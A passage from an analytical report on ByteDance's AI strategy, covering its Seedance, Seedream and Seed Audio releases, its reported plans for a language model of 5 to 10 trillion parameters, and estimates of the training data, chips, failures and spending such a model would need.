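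Video models also need less powerful chips, according to 陈 and 高. Seedance therefore supports Zhang's belief that patience and heavy spending can beat the usual methods. It does not support the stronger claim that they will do so in coding, where the teacher models are better and ByteDance's own data is worse.

ByteDance has kept improving its media models. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, about a month later than planned. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 images, videos and sound recordings as references. DoNews' *字节跳动发布Seedream 5.5图像模型* (2026) reports that Seedream 5.5, an image model released on 9 November, can edit a picture a hundred times without changing the parts that should stay the same. Seed Audio 1.5 followed three weeks later and generates up to six minutes of sound at once, according to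 EconoTimes' *ByteDance’s Seed Audio 1.5 Enables Six-Minute Audio Generation* (2026). ByteDance may release Seedance 3.0, the next version of its video generator, in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

### A much larger language model

For its language models, ByteDance is relying mainly on size. 陈 and 高 reported plans for more than 5 trillion parameters. The Financial Times reported up to 10 trillion, over three times as many as K3 has. The reports also differ on how far the project had got by August. According to LatePost's sources and Gao's summary of the Financial Times story, ByteDance was still discussing it. According to 钛媒体's summary of the same story, pre-training had already begun and needed three to six months to complete. Xiang Liang, the head of Seed's foundation team, leads the project and works with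 Shen Ke, who is in charge of pre-training data.

钛媒体 doubts that there is enough text to train such a model. It cites DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that training data should grow in step with a model's parameters, and Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good public text written by people. The usual rule of thumb from Chinchilla is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, two-thirds of the supply. But the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. A model this large would almost certainly use only a small share of them for each token, so by the same rule it would need far less text.

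Computing power is a more serious constraint. The number of chips needed is roughly

$$\frac{6 N_a D}{F\,u\,t}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of parameters active for each token, $D$ the number of training tokens, $F$ a chip's top speed, $u$ the share of that speed the lab achieves and $t$ the time available. Suppose 300 billion of the 10 trillion parameters are active and Seed trains on 50 trillion tokens, which would fit Zhu's remark that American labs use several times as much data as Chinese ones. An H20 does about 148 trillion calculations a second at standard precision. With the 55% efficiency that ByteDance reported for MegaScale, training would take about 70,000 H20s for six months. Using 200 trillion tokens, as Zhu thinks the Americans do, would take 280,000.

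Gao describes ByteDance's training clusters as having tens of thousands of chips, so the smaller run looks possible and the larger one doesn't, unless ByteDance uses faster chips abroad or less precise arithmetic. Keeping so many chips running is also difficult. In Gao's example, each chip fails once in 100,000 hours on average, so a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every ten hours, and one of 70,000 would have one about every hour and a half, or roughly 3,000 over six months. The system must save its progress constantly and restart without losing much work. Gao argues that labs that distill never have to learn how to do this. That is wrong about Moonshot, which pre-trained Kimi K3 itself, though it may also have taken from Claude.

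ByteDance can pay for the attempt. 钛媒体 puts its capital spending at more than 150 billion yuan in 2025, including about 90 billion for AI computing, and more than 200 billion in 2026. Bloomberg's May report gave a much higher figure for 2026, $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan), and managers were considering $100 billion for 2027. The two 2026 figures could both be right if 200 billion yuan was an earlier budget, but the dollar amounts were proposals, not money already spent.

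Guo Daya, a researcher Zhang recruited from DeepSeek, came for high pay and now controls all of Seed's coding resources, according to 陈 and 高. ByteDance also made its data team a top-level department, AI Data and Security, because a lab that won't copy rival models' answers has to find or make its own. The head of that department has reportedly left, according to 钛媒体. In August, Seed's foundation-model team set up four new units, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

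The reorganization continued. By November Zhou Chang, who had run Seed's work on models that handle images and video, was gone, and Zeng Yan, the head of pre-training for Seedance, was rising quickly. In *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, 钛媒体 interprets a new paper of hers as the roadmap for the 10-trillion-parameter model. That is only one outlet's view, but her promotion suggests that ByteDance wants to apply what worked for its video models to its language models. If pre-training was under way by mid-August and takes three to six months, it should finish between mid-November and mid-February. Seed would then still have to do post-training, the stage in which its rivals are accused of using Claude.
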